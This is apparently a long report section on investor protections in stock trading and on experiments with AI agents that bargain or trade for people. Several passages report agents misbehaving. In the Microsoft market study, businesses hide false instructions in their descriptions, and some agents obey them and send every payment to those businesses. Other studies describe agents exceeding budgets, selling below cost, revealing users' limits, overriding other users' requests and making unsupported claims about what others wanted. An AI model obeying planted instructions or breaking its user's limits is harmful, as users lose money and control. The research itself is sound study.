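In May 2010, officials chose the 60 per cent cut-off for cancelling trades after those trades had taken place. The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Changes Relating to Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2010) approved thresholds that exchanges would set in advance, including 30 per cent for events that affected 20 or more securities. Under that threshold, the hypothetical saver who sold $50 shares at $21 would have had her trade cancelled and avoided a $2,900 loss, but the one who sold at $45 would still have lost $500.

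Because the thresholds are set in advance, buyers also know which bargains they can keep, so bidding in a crash is less risky. When the exchanges asked to make the rules permanent, one told the SEC (2022) that investors would benefit from the greater certainty. That is plausible, but nobody can observe the bids that traders would have withheld under the old system. Price bands now block the most extreme trades, so exchanges normally let any trade within the band stand.

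Blocking a mistaken order is better than cancelling the trades it causes. In late 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers with direct access to a market to check every order before it reaches the market. Their systems must reject orders that exceed a customer's credit limit or whose size or price looks like a mistake.

Such checks work only if firms build them properly. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Knight had no adequate check that the orders leaving its system matched those coming in, and the SEC fined it $12 million in 2013. Citigroup's controls worked better in 2022, blocking more than half of its mistaken order.

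Knight and Citigroup bore most of the cost of their own mistakes. Checks on size and credit protect a saver less, because her order to sell 200 shares at any price is small and she owns the shares. She needs a check on the price. NYSE lists price checks among the improvements brokers made under the rule, but a check that stops a million-dollar error may still let her sell at 20 per cent below a fair price.

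### Brokers who send orders where they are paid most

A price band doesn't help a client whose broker picks the wrong exchange. Many US exchanges pay a rebate to the broker whose waiting order trades and charge a fee to the broker on the other side. A retail broker usually keeps the rebate, while the client bears the consequences of the broker's choice of exchange.

Suppose a saver wants to buy 200 shares and bids $50.00. Exchange A pays a rebate of 0.25 cents a share and charges sellers 0.3 cents. Exchange B pays no rebate and charges sellers nothing. Her broker posts the bid on A to earn 50 cents. Sellers' brokers prefer B because it is cheaper, so bids at $50.00 on B trade first. What happens next depends on how many sellers there are:

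| Sellers | Bids on exchange B | The saver's bid on exchange A |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Trade at $50.00 | Doesn't trade; the price rises to $50.10 and the same shares cost her $20 more |
| Many | Trade at $50.00 | Trades at $50.00, just before the price falls to $49.90 |

In *Can Brokers Have It All?*, Battalio, Corwin and Jennings (2016) tested whether clients miss good purchases and make bad ones when brokers send orders wherever they are paid most. They examined the routing reports of ten well-known US retail brokers from late 2012 and found four that appeared to route orders this way. These brokers sold customers' immediate orders to wholesalers and sent waiting orders to the exchanges with large rebates. They also compared waiting orders on different exchanges. Orders on exchanges with higher fees and rebates were less likely to trade, and when they did trade, the price was more likely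 to move against the customer.

The study shows that the broker's interest conflicts with the quality of the customer's trade. It doesn't show that customers were worse off overall, because rebates may have paid for lower commissions. The SEC planned an experiment that would have changed fees and rebates for only some shares, but exchanges sued and a court struck it down in 2020. In 2024 the SEC voted to lower the maximum fee from 0.3 cents a share to 0.1, which would leave less money for rebates. According to the investment newsletter *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (Gayed, 2026), SEC staff now plan new recommendations on that limit.

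Europe has gone further. A 2024 EU law bans brokers from accepting payment from wholesalers and other trading venues for sending them individuals' orders, although it let countries where the practice already existed, such as Germany, delay the ban until 30 June 2026. The UK effectively stopped such payments in 2012. The CFA Institute found in *Payment for Order Flow in the United Kingdom* (2016) that the share of small trades at the best quoted price rose from 65 per cent in 2010 to more than 90 per cent in 2014. The rise is encouraging, but British markets changed in other ways during those years, and the study had no unaffected group for comparison.

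Evidence from before the EU ban was mixed. In 2022 the Dutch regulator found that most trades on the venues it examined that paid brokers for orders got worse prices than were available elsewhere. Germany's regulator found that small orders for shares in large companies often still cost less on such venues once the brokers' low fees were counted. A ban could therefore improve prices and still leave some small investors paying more in total. It is too early to say which effect is larger.

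### Why a client can't check her own broker

A broker has a legal duty of best execution, which is to seek the most favourable terms reasonably available for a client's order. The US rule, enforced mainly by the brokers' regulator FINRA, requires "reasonable diligence", not the best possible price on every trade. Brokers that don't examine each order individually must review the quality of their customers' trades at least once a quarter and compare it with what other venues offer. Law360's *FINRA Fines Tastytrade Over Best Execution Rule Compliance* reports that in July 2026 the broker Tastytrade agreed to pay $850,000 to settle claims that it had failed to do these reviews properly.

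A client can see the price she paid but not the price another broker would have got at the same instant. Comparing trades made at different times doesn't help much, because prices move. Suppose her broker's prices are half a cent a share worse than a rival's, and price movements typically add or subtract five cents a share on each trade. The average of n trades then has a random error of 5/√n cents. She would need 400 trades, or about 33 years of trading once a month, to bring that error down to a quarter of a cent, which is half the difference she is looking for.

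Schwarz, Barber and colleagues avoided this problem in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades* (2022) by placing about 85,000 small orders, sending identical orders to several brokers at the same time. The average cost of buying and then selling ranged from 0.07 per cent at the best account to 0.46 per cent at the worst. Wholesalers gave customers of different brokers different prices for the same trade, and the payments that brokers received were too small to explain the gap.

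These results complicate the case for banning payments. A broker that takes no payments may still get poor prices because it bargains badly with wholesalers or doesn't monitor them. This is an agent gap like any other, and it can cost the client far more than speed races do.

Regulators can detect harm that an individual client can't see. In December 2020 the SEC found that the broker Robinhood had accepted unusually high payments from wholesalers in return for worse prices for its customers, while telling them its prices matched or beat its competitors'. Between 2016 and 2019 this cost customers $34.1 million, even after accounting for the commissions they saved. Robinhood paid a $65 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case shows that a broker's duty to its customers can be enforced, but by then customers had been trading on those terms for years.

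### What published statistics changed

Since 2001, US trading venues have had to publish monthly statistics on how well they execute orders. *Public Disclosure and Private Decisions* (Boehmer, Jennings and Wei, 2007) found that venues that reported low costs and fast execution later received more orders. *Information Disclosure and Market Quality* (Zhao and Chung, 2007) found that spreads fell after the rule took effect. That fall is hard to attribute to disclosure alone, because US exchanges had switched to one-cent price steps only months earlier. The change in where brokers sent orders is more direct evidence that people read the reports.

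Those readers were mostly professionals. The law firm Sidley writes in *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Disclosure of Order Execution Information* (2024) that the reports were too complicated to help ordinary investors much. The reports also described trading venues, so an investor couldn't look up her own broker.

In 2024 the SEC added new statistics to the reports and required larger brokers to publish them too, along with a short summary that anyone can read. One of the new statistics compares the spread that customers paid with the publicly quoted spread. If the best prices are $50.00 and $50.02 and a customer buys at $50.017, she pays 0.7 cents above the midpoint instead of one cent, so the figure is 70 per cent. A lower figure is better for the customer. The SEC later moved the compliance deadline from December 2025 to 1 August 2026.

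The reports pool all customers' trades, so a saver no longer needs to make 400 trades herself to compare brokers. But averages can mislead if one broker's customers trade mainly in large companies and another's in small ones. The reports also don't force brokers to improve. When the SEC proposed these disclosures, it also proposed its own best-execution standard and auctions in which trading firms would compete for individuals' orders. The industry broadly opposed both, according to PLANADVISER's *Broker/Dealers Will Be Required by SEC Rule to Disclose More Information*, and the SEC withdrew them in June 2025.

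### A rule that checks every trade

The order-protection rule, which the SEC proposed to repeal in June 2026, is simpler to enforce than best execution. If one exchange offers shares at $50.00, another venue generally can't sell them to a saver at $50.01. A computer can check this for each trade. The rule protects the saver even if her broker is careless and she has never heard of it.

The rule also requires brokers to monitor every exchange, however small. Gayed reports the SEC's estimate that a broker connected to all 17 pays about $5.7 million a year for data and connections. The SEC estimates that repeal would bring total benefits of $54.2 million to $77.0 million a year. It doesn't expect the average quality of individuals' immediate trades to change significantly, but acknowledges that some orders could get worse prices. Finance Magnates reports that Citadel Securities, which trades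 against many of those orders, urged the SEC to keep the rule, arguing that repeal could hurt individual investors.

The rule remained in force in December 2026. An SEC official said in October that a decision on repealing it would probably come in the first quarter of 2027. If the SEC repeals it, researchers should have a few months of the new execution reports as a baseline. They will need to examine more than the average, because a small number of customers with careless brokers could lose a lot without changing the average much.

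### Equal access to prices and connections

US exchanges are not allowed to send prices to the buyers of their direct feeds before sending them to the public feed. In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange paid $5 million to settle SEC charges that it had sent prices to those buyers first. The public feed can still arrive later, because it has to combine prices from every exchange. Judging by Bartlett and McCrary's estimate, removing that delay would save ordinary investors very little.

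An exchange can also give customers unequal service while charging them the same price. India's National Stock Exchange began offering co-location to trading firms in 2010. Its software sent each price update to the firms one at a time, in the order they had connected to a server that day. If each copy took ten microseconds to send, the hundredth firm would receive the price about a millisecond after the first. Firms could gain an advantage by logging on early or finding a server with few users. One broker, OPG Securities, also connected repeatedly to a backup server that carried little traffic.

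A whistleblower described the problem in 2015, after the exchange had begun switching to a system that sends prices to everyone at once. In 2019 India's market regulator ordered the exchange to give up about 6.25 billion rupees (roughly $90 million) plus interest. An appeal tribunal overturned that order in 2023 and instead made the exchange pay 1 billion rupees for not taking enough care. In 2024 the regulator dropped its claim that the exchange and the broker had colluded, because it lacked evidence. After nearly a decade, investigators had found it easier to show that access was unequal than to identify who had lost money because of it.

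The best evidence that equal access helps is still Shkilko and Sokolov's finding that rain stopped affecting trading costs once anyone could buy microwave data. The wider access came from a commercial decision, not a rule. It probably helped because rival market makers could afford the data and use it, but a saver still needs one of those firms to compete for her order.

Europe lacked a common record of prices for most of this period. Its shares trade on many venues in different countries, and a client who wanted to check a trade had to buy data from several of them or trust the broker. The 2024 law that banned payments to brokers also provides for a shared feed, which would show the best bid and offer across the EU. Traders who compete in microseconds will keep using direct feeds. The shared feed would be more useful to a fund or regulator checking whether a broker could have got a better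 price.

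## Experiments in which AI agents bargain for people

Competing firms and a public quote help protect a person who buys shares, but someone whose AI agent haggles over a second-hand bicycle may have neither. If Rubinstein's model is a good guide, having the weaker agent in such a negotiation could cost far more than speed races cost investors. Since 2025, researchers have been measuring these losses by having AI agents bargain with each other, usually over imaginary purchases but in one case over real belongings that people wanted to sell.

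### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. An AI interviewer spent less than ten minutes asking each person what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each person then received $100 to spend and an agent built on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system, and nobody could intervene once trading began.

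Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants later exchanged the goods as agreed in one of the all-Opus versions, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Stock market researchers can rarely assign agents at random, but here chance decided who had the weaker agent, so owning more desirable things can't explain why Opus users did better.

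For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12 and the mean about $20, so using Haiku instead of Opus cost a person roughly an eighth of the mean price. Speed races in London cost investors about half a basis point, or a tenth of a cent on a $20 purchase.

Some differences were much larger. One Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. In another version of the market, a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to $35.

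Opus users also completed about two more deals each than Haiku users, in a market where the average person took part in between five and six. An item was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell if an Opus agent offered it, but that difference was not statistically significant. At around $2.50 a deal, a person with Haiku lost roughly $10 to $15 on prices over the week. The extra deals may have been worth more than the better prices, but nobody can say what the missing deals would have been worth to Haiku users.

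Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Buyers who did so didn't pay less. Sellers who did received about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews. Users with the weaker model therefore couldn't make up for it just by telling their agent to bargain hard.

The price estimates cover only the deals that agents chose to make. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, part of the $2.68 comes from searching rather than haggling. The participants were volunteers from one AI company trading with colleagues, and some told their agents to be nice. A commercial seller would probably have exploited a weak opponent more.

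### Why users of the weaker model didn't complain

After trading ended, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being balanced. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were slightly more satisfied with their deals, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 ranked their Haiku results higher.

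Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. This is plausible, but the survey was too small to show it reliably. With 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant. The average fairness rating may also hide a disadvantage that people did notice. If one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, ratings of Haiku's low-priced sales and high-priced purchases would have pulled the average in opposite directions.

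Some of the 11 may have been right, because whether an agent bought something its user liked could easily matter more than a few dollars' difference in price.

Participants could compare all four results before ranking them, whereas the user of a commercial service would see only one. A saver can check her broker against statistics that pool many customers' trades in identical shares, but a used folding bike has no exact equivalent. One such bike sold for $38, and the experimenters had to run the same market again with a different model to find out that a better agent would have sold it for $65. A company that supplies agents could do this routinely, but its customers couldn't.

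### Losses on laptops and houses

Earlier experiments covered more expensive goods and larger differences in ability. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, and had AI agents negotiate the sale of 50 of them. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, which another AI model had estimated, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget.

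Zhu and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as the strong model. They compared it with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using the 39 negotiations that every pairing completed:

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount from retail price | Average payment, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | |
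| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | About 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | About 2% more |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | About 1% more |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | About 14% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | About 8% less |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | About 7% less |

The last column mostly reflects house prices. The average payment between two strong agents was $1.4 million, and cheap goods hardly affect an average that large. The average discounts, which give each product equal weight, suggest a larger loss for buyers than the last column does. With GPT-3.5 as their agent, buyers paid 97.0 per cent of the retail price instead of 93.9 per cent, about 3 per cent more.

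Zhu and colleagues also describe the 14 per cent as a fall in what the seller "earns", but it is a fall in revenue, and profit could fall by a much larger percentage. Suppose a shop pays $700 for a laptop that retails for $1,000. At the average discounts in the table, a strong agent sells it for $939 and GPT-3.5 sells it for $826. The shop's profit falls by almost half, from $239 to $126.

The seller's choice of model mattered much more than the buyer's. Against a GPT-3.5 seller, the best and worst buyers obtained discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. When the buyer was GPT-3.5, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. In Project Deal, the stronger model was worth about the same to buyers and sellers. The difference may arise because the seller's agent knows the wholesale cost. It can use that cost to judge how far to lower the price, or can lower the price all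 the way to it, while the buyer's agent has to guess. Shoppers who deal with a retailer's agent often won't know the wholesale cost either.

### Capable models that bargain badly

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) found that more capable models got better deals among models from the same company, but not always among models from different companies. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller negotiated how much the buyer would order and pay, and divided the resulting profit. The buyer knew more about demand than the seller.

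When GPT-5.2 bought from another copy of itself, the buyer got 37.9 per cent of the profit. Replacing the buyer with the smaller GPT-5-mini reduced this to 35.2 per cent. But when companies' best models faced each other, Alibaba's Qwen kept 27 per cent of the profit as a seller, while Google's Gemini kept 48 per cent. Qwen seems to concede readily when selling, although it is generally capable. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, buyers received an average of 40 per cent with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's.

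A client therefore can't judge how well an agent bargains from its scores in mathematics or programming. The skill that matters in an agent gap depends on the deal, and how a model makes concessions may matter more than its intelligence.

General ability did help agents avoid unprofitable contracts. One side accepted a contract that lost it money in 19.2 per cent of negotiations between the least capable models, 0.6 per cent of those between mid-range models and none of those between the best models. Liang and Xu recommend software that checks the profit before a weak agent can sign. Such a check would work like a minimum price on a stop-loss order, and it doesn't require a more capable agent.

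Better models also bargained for longer. The best took an average of 3.25 rounds and achieved 98.9 per cent of the highest possible joint profit, before subtracting losses from delay. The least capable took 2.75 rounds and achieved 91.0 per cent. In theory, perfectly rational bargainers would have needed an average of 1.25 rounds. The rules reduced profit with every round, so the agents lost between 21 and 34 per cent of the highest possible profit to delay. If each extra round reduces profit by 10 per cent, for example, a deal in the third round is worth 81 per cent of the same deal in the first.

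Real agents can exchange several offers in a few seconds, and most deals lose almost no value in that time. Liang and Xu therefore treat the loss of value from delay as a stress test, not an estimate. That loss would be more realistic for the last hotel room in a busy week, which another customer might book while two agents negotiate the price.

The cost of waiting also affected how the two sides split the profit, as in Rubinstein's model. Each agent's instructions stated how much value its side lost by waiting, and these figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the split that the experiment could explain. A company could therefore gain by telling its agent to act as if delay cost less than it really does. This may work better than the vague requests for toughness in Project Deal, but the experiment made it unusually easy because each agent knew the other's stated patience and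 had no reason to doubt it. A real opponent might suspect a bluff. The most profitable level of stated patience also differed between models and between buyers and sellers.

### Agents that reveal what their users can pay

Many of the losses in Zhu and colleagues' experiment came from simple mistakes. Buyers' agents had instructions not to reveal the budget unless necessary, but weaker ones often gave it as soon as the seller asked. The seller then proposed a price close to the budget, and the buyer's agent accepted. With a budget of $1,200 for a $1,000 laptop, an agent might agree to pay $1,150 because the price is "within budget". All the weaker models sometimes paid more than the retail price when the budget allowed it.

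Sandwich bots exploit the same kind of information, but a trader on Ethereum has to state her price tolerance for her order to work. The laptop buyer's agent gained nothing by revealing its information.

Giving an agent a generous budget may cost the user money even if the agent keeps the budget secret. Agents with high budgets tended to accept any price they could afford, and their average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller than that of agents with low budgets. Part of this difference is automatic, since an agent with $850 to spend on a $1,000 laptop needs a discount to buy it without breaking its instructions. A user could understate her budget, but she would then miss some purchases she would have been happy to make.

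Some agents broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in about 12 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6 per cent, usually when the budget was low. Qwen2.5-7B also sold below cost in about 8 per cent of cases. Other negotiations ran to the limit of 30 rounds because the buyer's agent kept asking for a discount after the seller had named a final price. A spending limit on the payment account would keep an agent within the budget, but it wouldn't prevent the agent from paying $1,150 for the laptop.

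Stronger models can also harm a user once they know her price limit. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In one game, two copies of the same model took turns proposing a price, and the final message could only accept or reject. The agents knew either that some price would suit both sides or exactly what the item was worth to each side.

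When negotiations were limited to two messages, the opening offer was an ultimatum, and exact information about both agents' limits benefited whichever agent made it. A GPT-5.1 seller that made the offer knowing only that a deal was possible received 69 per cent of the gains from successful deals. When each agent knew the other's limit, the seller received 97 per cent. When the buyer made the offer instead, the same information cut the seller's share from 27 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

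Longer negotiations were usually fairer, though not for every model. With six messages and full information, Claude Opus 5.5 divided the gains almost equally. Sellers using xAI's Grok 4.7 still got 98.7 per cent of the gains when they spoke first and 17.4 per cent when the buyer did. The agent that spoke first could also make the last offer, in the fifth message. GPT-5.1 made that offer in 57 per cent of negotiations when it knew the other side's limit and 17 per cent when it didn't. When it made the offer, it usually demanded more than it had before.

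Both agents in each negotiation used the same model, so this harm did not come from a difference in skill. A better agent might not have helped the user. She would have needed to keep her limit private or have another seller available.

Full information can also prevent deals. Erdogan and colleagues set up a market in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price and could not revise it. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains when they knew only who valued the item most and who could sell it most cheaply. That fell to 64 per cent when they knew exactly what the item was worth to each buyer and what it cost each seller. Suppose an item is worth $80 to a buyer and costs a seller $40. If the buyer offers $45 because he knows the seller's cost, and the seller asks $75 because she knows what the item is worth to him, the offer is below the asking price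 and they lose a deal worth $40 between them.

Agents still benefit from sharing some information. When two agents traded ten kinds of goods, which made many exchanges possible, exact information about each other's preferences helped all ten models propose better exchanges and nine of them achieve larger gains. An agent booking a holiday should probably say that its user cares most about the beach, but it doesn't need to say that she would pay $300 a night.

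### Taking the first offer

A buyer with several sellers to choose from should be harder to exploit, provided her agent compares them. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Each customer's agent was told to meet all of the customer's requirements at the lowest price. It searched for restaurants or building contractors, asked the businesses' agents about their services and received priced offers.

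Depending on the model and the type of business, agents accepted the first offer to arrive between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of responding first at 10 to 30 times, though the smallest advantage they report is 4.5 times, for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 when hiring contractors. The most capable models' choices depended on the order in which offers arrived and very little on the order in which search results listed the businesses.

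Taking the first offer hurts a customer only if a better one would have come soon after. Another test suggests that this happened. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit to restaurant customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them. The long lists may also have confused some of the models.

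A restaurant in such a market would do better to invest in a faster agent than in better food. Trading firms race for speed in a similar way because exchange rules put the first message ahead of the others. Here, the restaurant's advantage comes from the customer's agent, which habitually favors the first offer. The agent could instead wait ten seconds, collect the offers and choose the best, as in a small batch auction with one buyer. The customer could make this change without anyone else changing the rules.

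Businesses could also mislead customers' agents in writing. In some tests, one business invented awards or hid false instructions in its description, such as one to choose it over all competitors. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to a business that did this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all these tricks. A stock trading algorithm reads mostly prices and quantities, so opponents can deceive it with fake orders but can't persuade it with words. An agent that reads ordinary language can fail in more ways, and opponents can look for them.

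### What an agent doesn't know about its user

One participant in Project Deal came to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had correctly guessed his taste from a short interview but had no information about his belongings.

Anthropic studied this problem directly in a second market, described in *Project Swap* (2026). Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for one they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so Anthropic could check how well each agent understood its user.

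The agent and its user agreed on which of two books was better 61 per cent of the time. The ten books make 45 pairs, so the agent got about 27 right, whereas guessing would have got 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agent still got about 18 pairs wrong. The agents traded well, and most of the market's shortfall came from what they didn't know about their users.

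An agent that bargains well for a cookbook does little for a reader who wants a thriller. The first thing to improve may be the agent's understanding of the person it represents, much as a broker's customers may lose more from inattention than from slowness. A longer interview could help the user more than a better model, though it would also give the agent more private information to leak.

Separate agents can cause problems even when their users have no reason to compete. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave groups of simulated users everyday tasks such as sharing a budget or placing a joint food order. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted. The best remedy depended on the task.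 Appointing a leader helped agents share a budget, and making them read their messages before ordering prevented some failed food orders. These results concern cooperation, so they don't show how much a weaker agent loses in a negotiation, but they suggest that giving everyone an equally good agent would not remove all the losses.

### Results from newer models

Newer models have superseded all those used in Project Deal, Zhu and colleagues' experiment and the Microsoft market. GPT-3.5, which produced many of the worst results, dates from 2022, so its overspending is weak evidence about the agents people would use at the end of 2026.

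The most basic mistakes seem to disappear as models improve. The best models Liang and Xu tested never accepted a contract that lost money for either side. But better models don't necessarily produce equal results, because a user's share depends on how her agent compares with the other side's. GPT-5-mini got a smaller share than GPT-5.2 in the same role, and Grok 4.7 was capable enough to take almost everything when it could make the last offer.

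Project Swap is the closest thing to a repeat of Project Deal. Anthropic re-ran each of the project's book markets dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. Unlike Project Deal, it doesn't give a price difference in dollars, because people were swapping books.

Erdogan and colleagues also paired different recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, but report only each pair's joint results, not which side did worse. Updating the estimate of about $2.50 a deal would require randomly assigning current models to real buyers and sellers, as Anthropic did in 2025. The results would be even more informative if the sellers were businesses trying to make a profit, since a shopper's agent will usually bargain with those.

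## Simulated markets in which AI agents trade for investors

When an AI agent overpays for a laptop, one buyer loses money. In a share market, hundreds of agents may hold the same stock, and each sale lowers the price the others see next. Researchers can't cause a crash in a real market to study this, so they put agents into simulated ones. They can rerun the same hour with different agents or a different rule, which exchange records don't allow, but the results depend on how they built the market.

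### One false headline

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, first recorded how three language models managed a holding of 300 shares. They presented 108 market situations, three times each, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and asked each model to buy, sell or hold. Half of the situations included a false report of bad news about the company. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time the report appeared, and Luna sold in 77 per cent of those cases. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the shares.

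The models differed more when only the price changed. Luna never traded without the headline. DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall but sometimes sold a losing position.

Wang and Saxena then filled a simulated market with agents that follow these recorded decisions. The agents trade a single stock for an hour, and its underlying value stays at $100. Selling pushes the price down, and value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is below $100. Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor and makes a decision every four minutes, about as long as one published trading agent took to reach a decision.

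With 100 DeepSeek agents, the false headline caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5 per cent) in 2 per cent of runs. The rate rose to 30 per cent with 150 agents, 92 per cent with 200, and 100 per cent with 300 or more. The other two models produced similar rates. With 400 agents, investors ended up 5.2 per cent worse off than if they had kept their shares. With 800 agents, they ended up 10.5 per cent worse off, or $3,150 on a holding of $30,000.

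Two hundred agents own only 60,000 shares. In a separate test without agents, a seller sold twice as many over ten minutes and lowered the price by 2.6 per cent. The agents lower the price more because each sells everything in one order and all the orders arrive within four minutes, faster than the value traders can buy. In one run with 400 agents, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. An investor whose agent had not traded would have lost nothing. The gains went to the value traders, who compared the price with what the share was worth, as the bidder at $70 did in the August 2015 example.

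A crash could happen without false news. That ten-minute sale turned into a flash crash in 94 per cent of runs when 300 DeepSeek agents were in the market, because some of them sold as their losses grew. Luna's agents ignored the fall and made no difference. In a simulated crash about as large as that of 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall from 9.2 to 17.3 per cent. When every client's agent made a decision every minute instead of every four, the price fell by 35.9 per cent, about twice as much.

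More variety among the agents reduced crashes, but less so when there were more agents. When agents took different lengths of time to decide, from one to ten minutes, 400 of them crashed the market in 13 per cent of headline runs, but 600 crashed it in 97 per cent. Giving DeepSeek agents five kinds of investor to represent, including a cautious retiree and a day trader, cut the crash rate with 200 agents to 4 per cent, but 400 still crashed the market every time. Mixing the three models barely reduced the crash rate.

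The basic version of the simulated market resembles the market for a thinly traded stock. A version five times as deep crashed in every run with 1,500 agents. That number is about 1 per cent of the AI-run trading accounts that the broker Robinhood had reported by September 2026. For a similar crash, however, those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share and follow the same model's decisions.

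### Safeguards that don't consult the model

Wang and Saxena tested three safeguards. The first lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The second caps each holding at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 per cent. The third blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The last two use prices and positions that a broker can observe, and they work without asking the language model anything. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell at its lowest point by an average of:

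| Safeguard | After the false headline | During the ten-minute sale | In a crash like that of 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Position and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| US price bands only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| *No agents in the market* | *0.1%* | *2.6%* | *9.2%* |

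The price bands that US exchanges use did not trigger a pause after the false headline, because the agents' orders arrived over four minutes, slowly enough for the bands to move down with the market.

The crash ends sooner if agents stop trading when they reach their loss limit. When Wang and Saxena instead used a stop-loss order that sold the shares at the same 3 per cent loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks, as each wave of sales set off the next. A client might reasonably choose a stop-loss order for her own account, but it is a dangerous default for a company to give to thousands of clients.

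The halt and the limits together helped investors even when the share deserved to fall. In runs where the news was true and the share lost 8 per cent of its value, agents without safeguards pushed the price about 10 per cent below the new value, and their investors did 4 to 6 percentage points worse than if they had held the share. The two safeguards prevented nearly all of this. However, the halt sometimes stops trading for no good reason. It interrupted 400 DeepSeek agents about 0.6 times in a calm hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times.

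Few designers seem to have adopted such safeguards. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published academic designs and found none that described a halt that bypasses the model. None of the seven with released code enforced a loss limit outside the model. Those designs are research prototypes, though, and a broker may add its own checks.

### Batch clearing with simple agents and with Claude

Taiwan's batch auctions served people and conventional algorithms. In *The Market Is the Reward*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested batch auctions with AI agents in a simulated prediction market. A contract in such a market pays out if a stated event happens, so its price can be read as a forecast. The contracts in the study were on whether certain datasets would be released within 12 days. Ten investors had strong agents and ten had weak ones. Ten slow traders had only private hints to go on and took part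 in 30 per cent of the trading rounds. Under continuous trading, the agents acted before the slow traders in each round, but batch auctions removed that head start.

In the first version, the agents were simple programs that estimated probabilities from the evidence. Batch clearing turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4, in the simulation's units, into a profit of 9.2 across 40 worlds. In the second version, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read the news and supplied the estimates. With these agents, batch clearing lowered the slow traders' average profit by 0.83, plus or minus 0.63. The fall was small and came from only six worlds, a test Chen and colleagues describe as a pilot, but there was no sign of the earlier benefit.

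The paper's explanation is that Claude's estimates were more moderate, so the agents no longer traded far ahead of the slow traders. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, and a slow trader has a hint that the dataset will be released. If confident agents with similar evidence buy first and push the price to 75 cents, she pays more than that. In a batch, she and the agents might all pay 70 cents. But if cautious agents push the price only to 55 cents, buying after them costs her little extra, so a batch can't save her much. In the version with simple programs, the two rules gave the same results when there were no slow traders.

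The market with Claude agents still scored better under batch clearing on an overall measure that rewards accurate prices and penalises wrongly settled contracts. This measure alone would not have shown that the slow traders no longer benefited.

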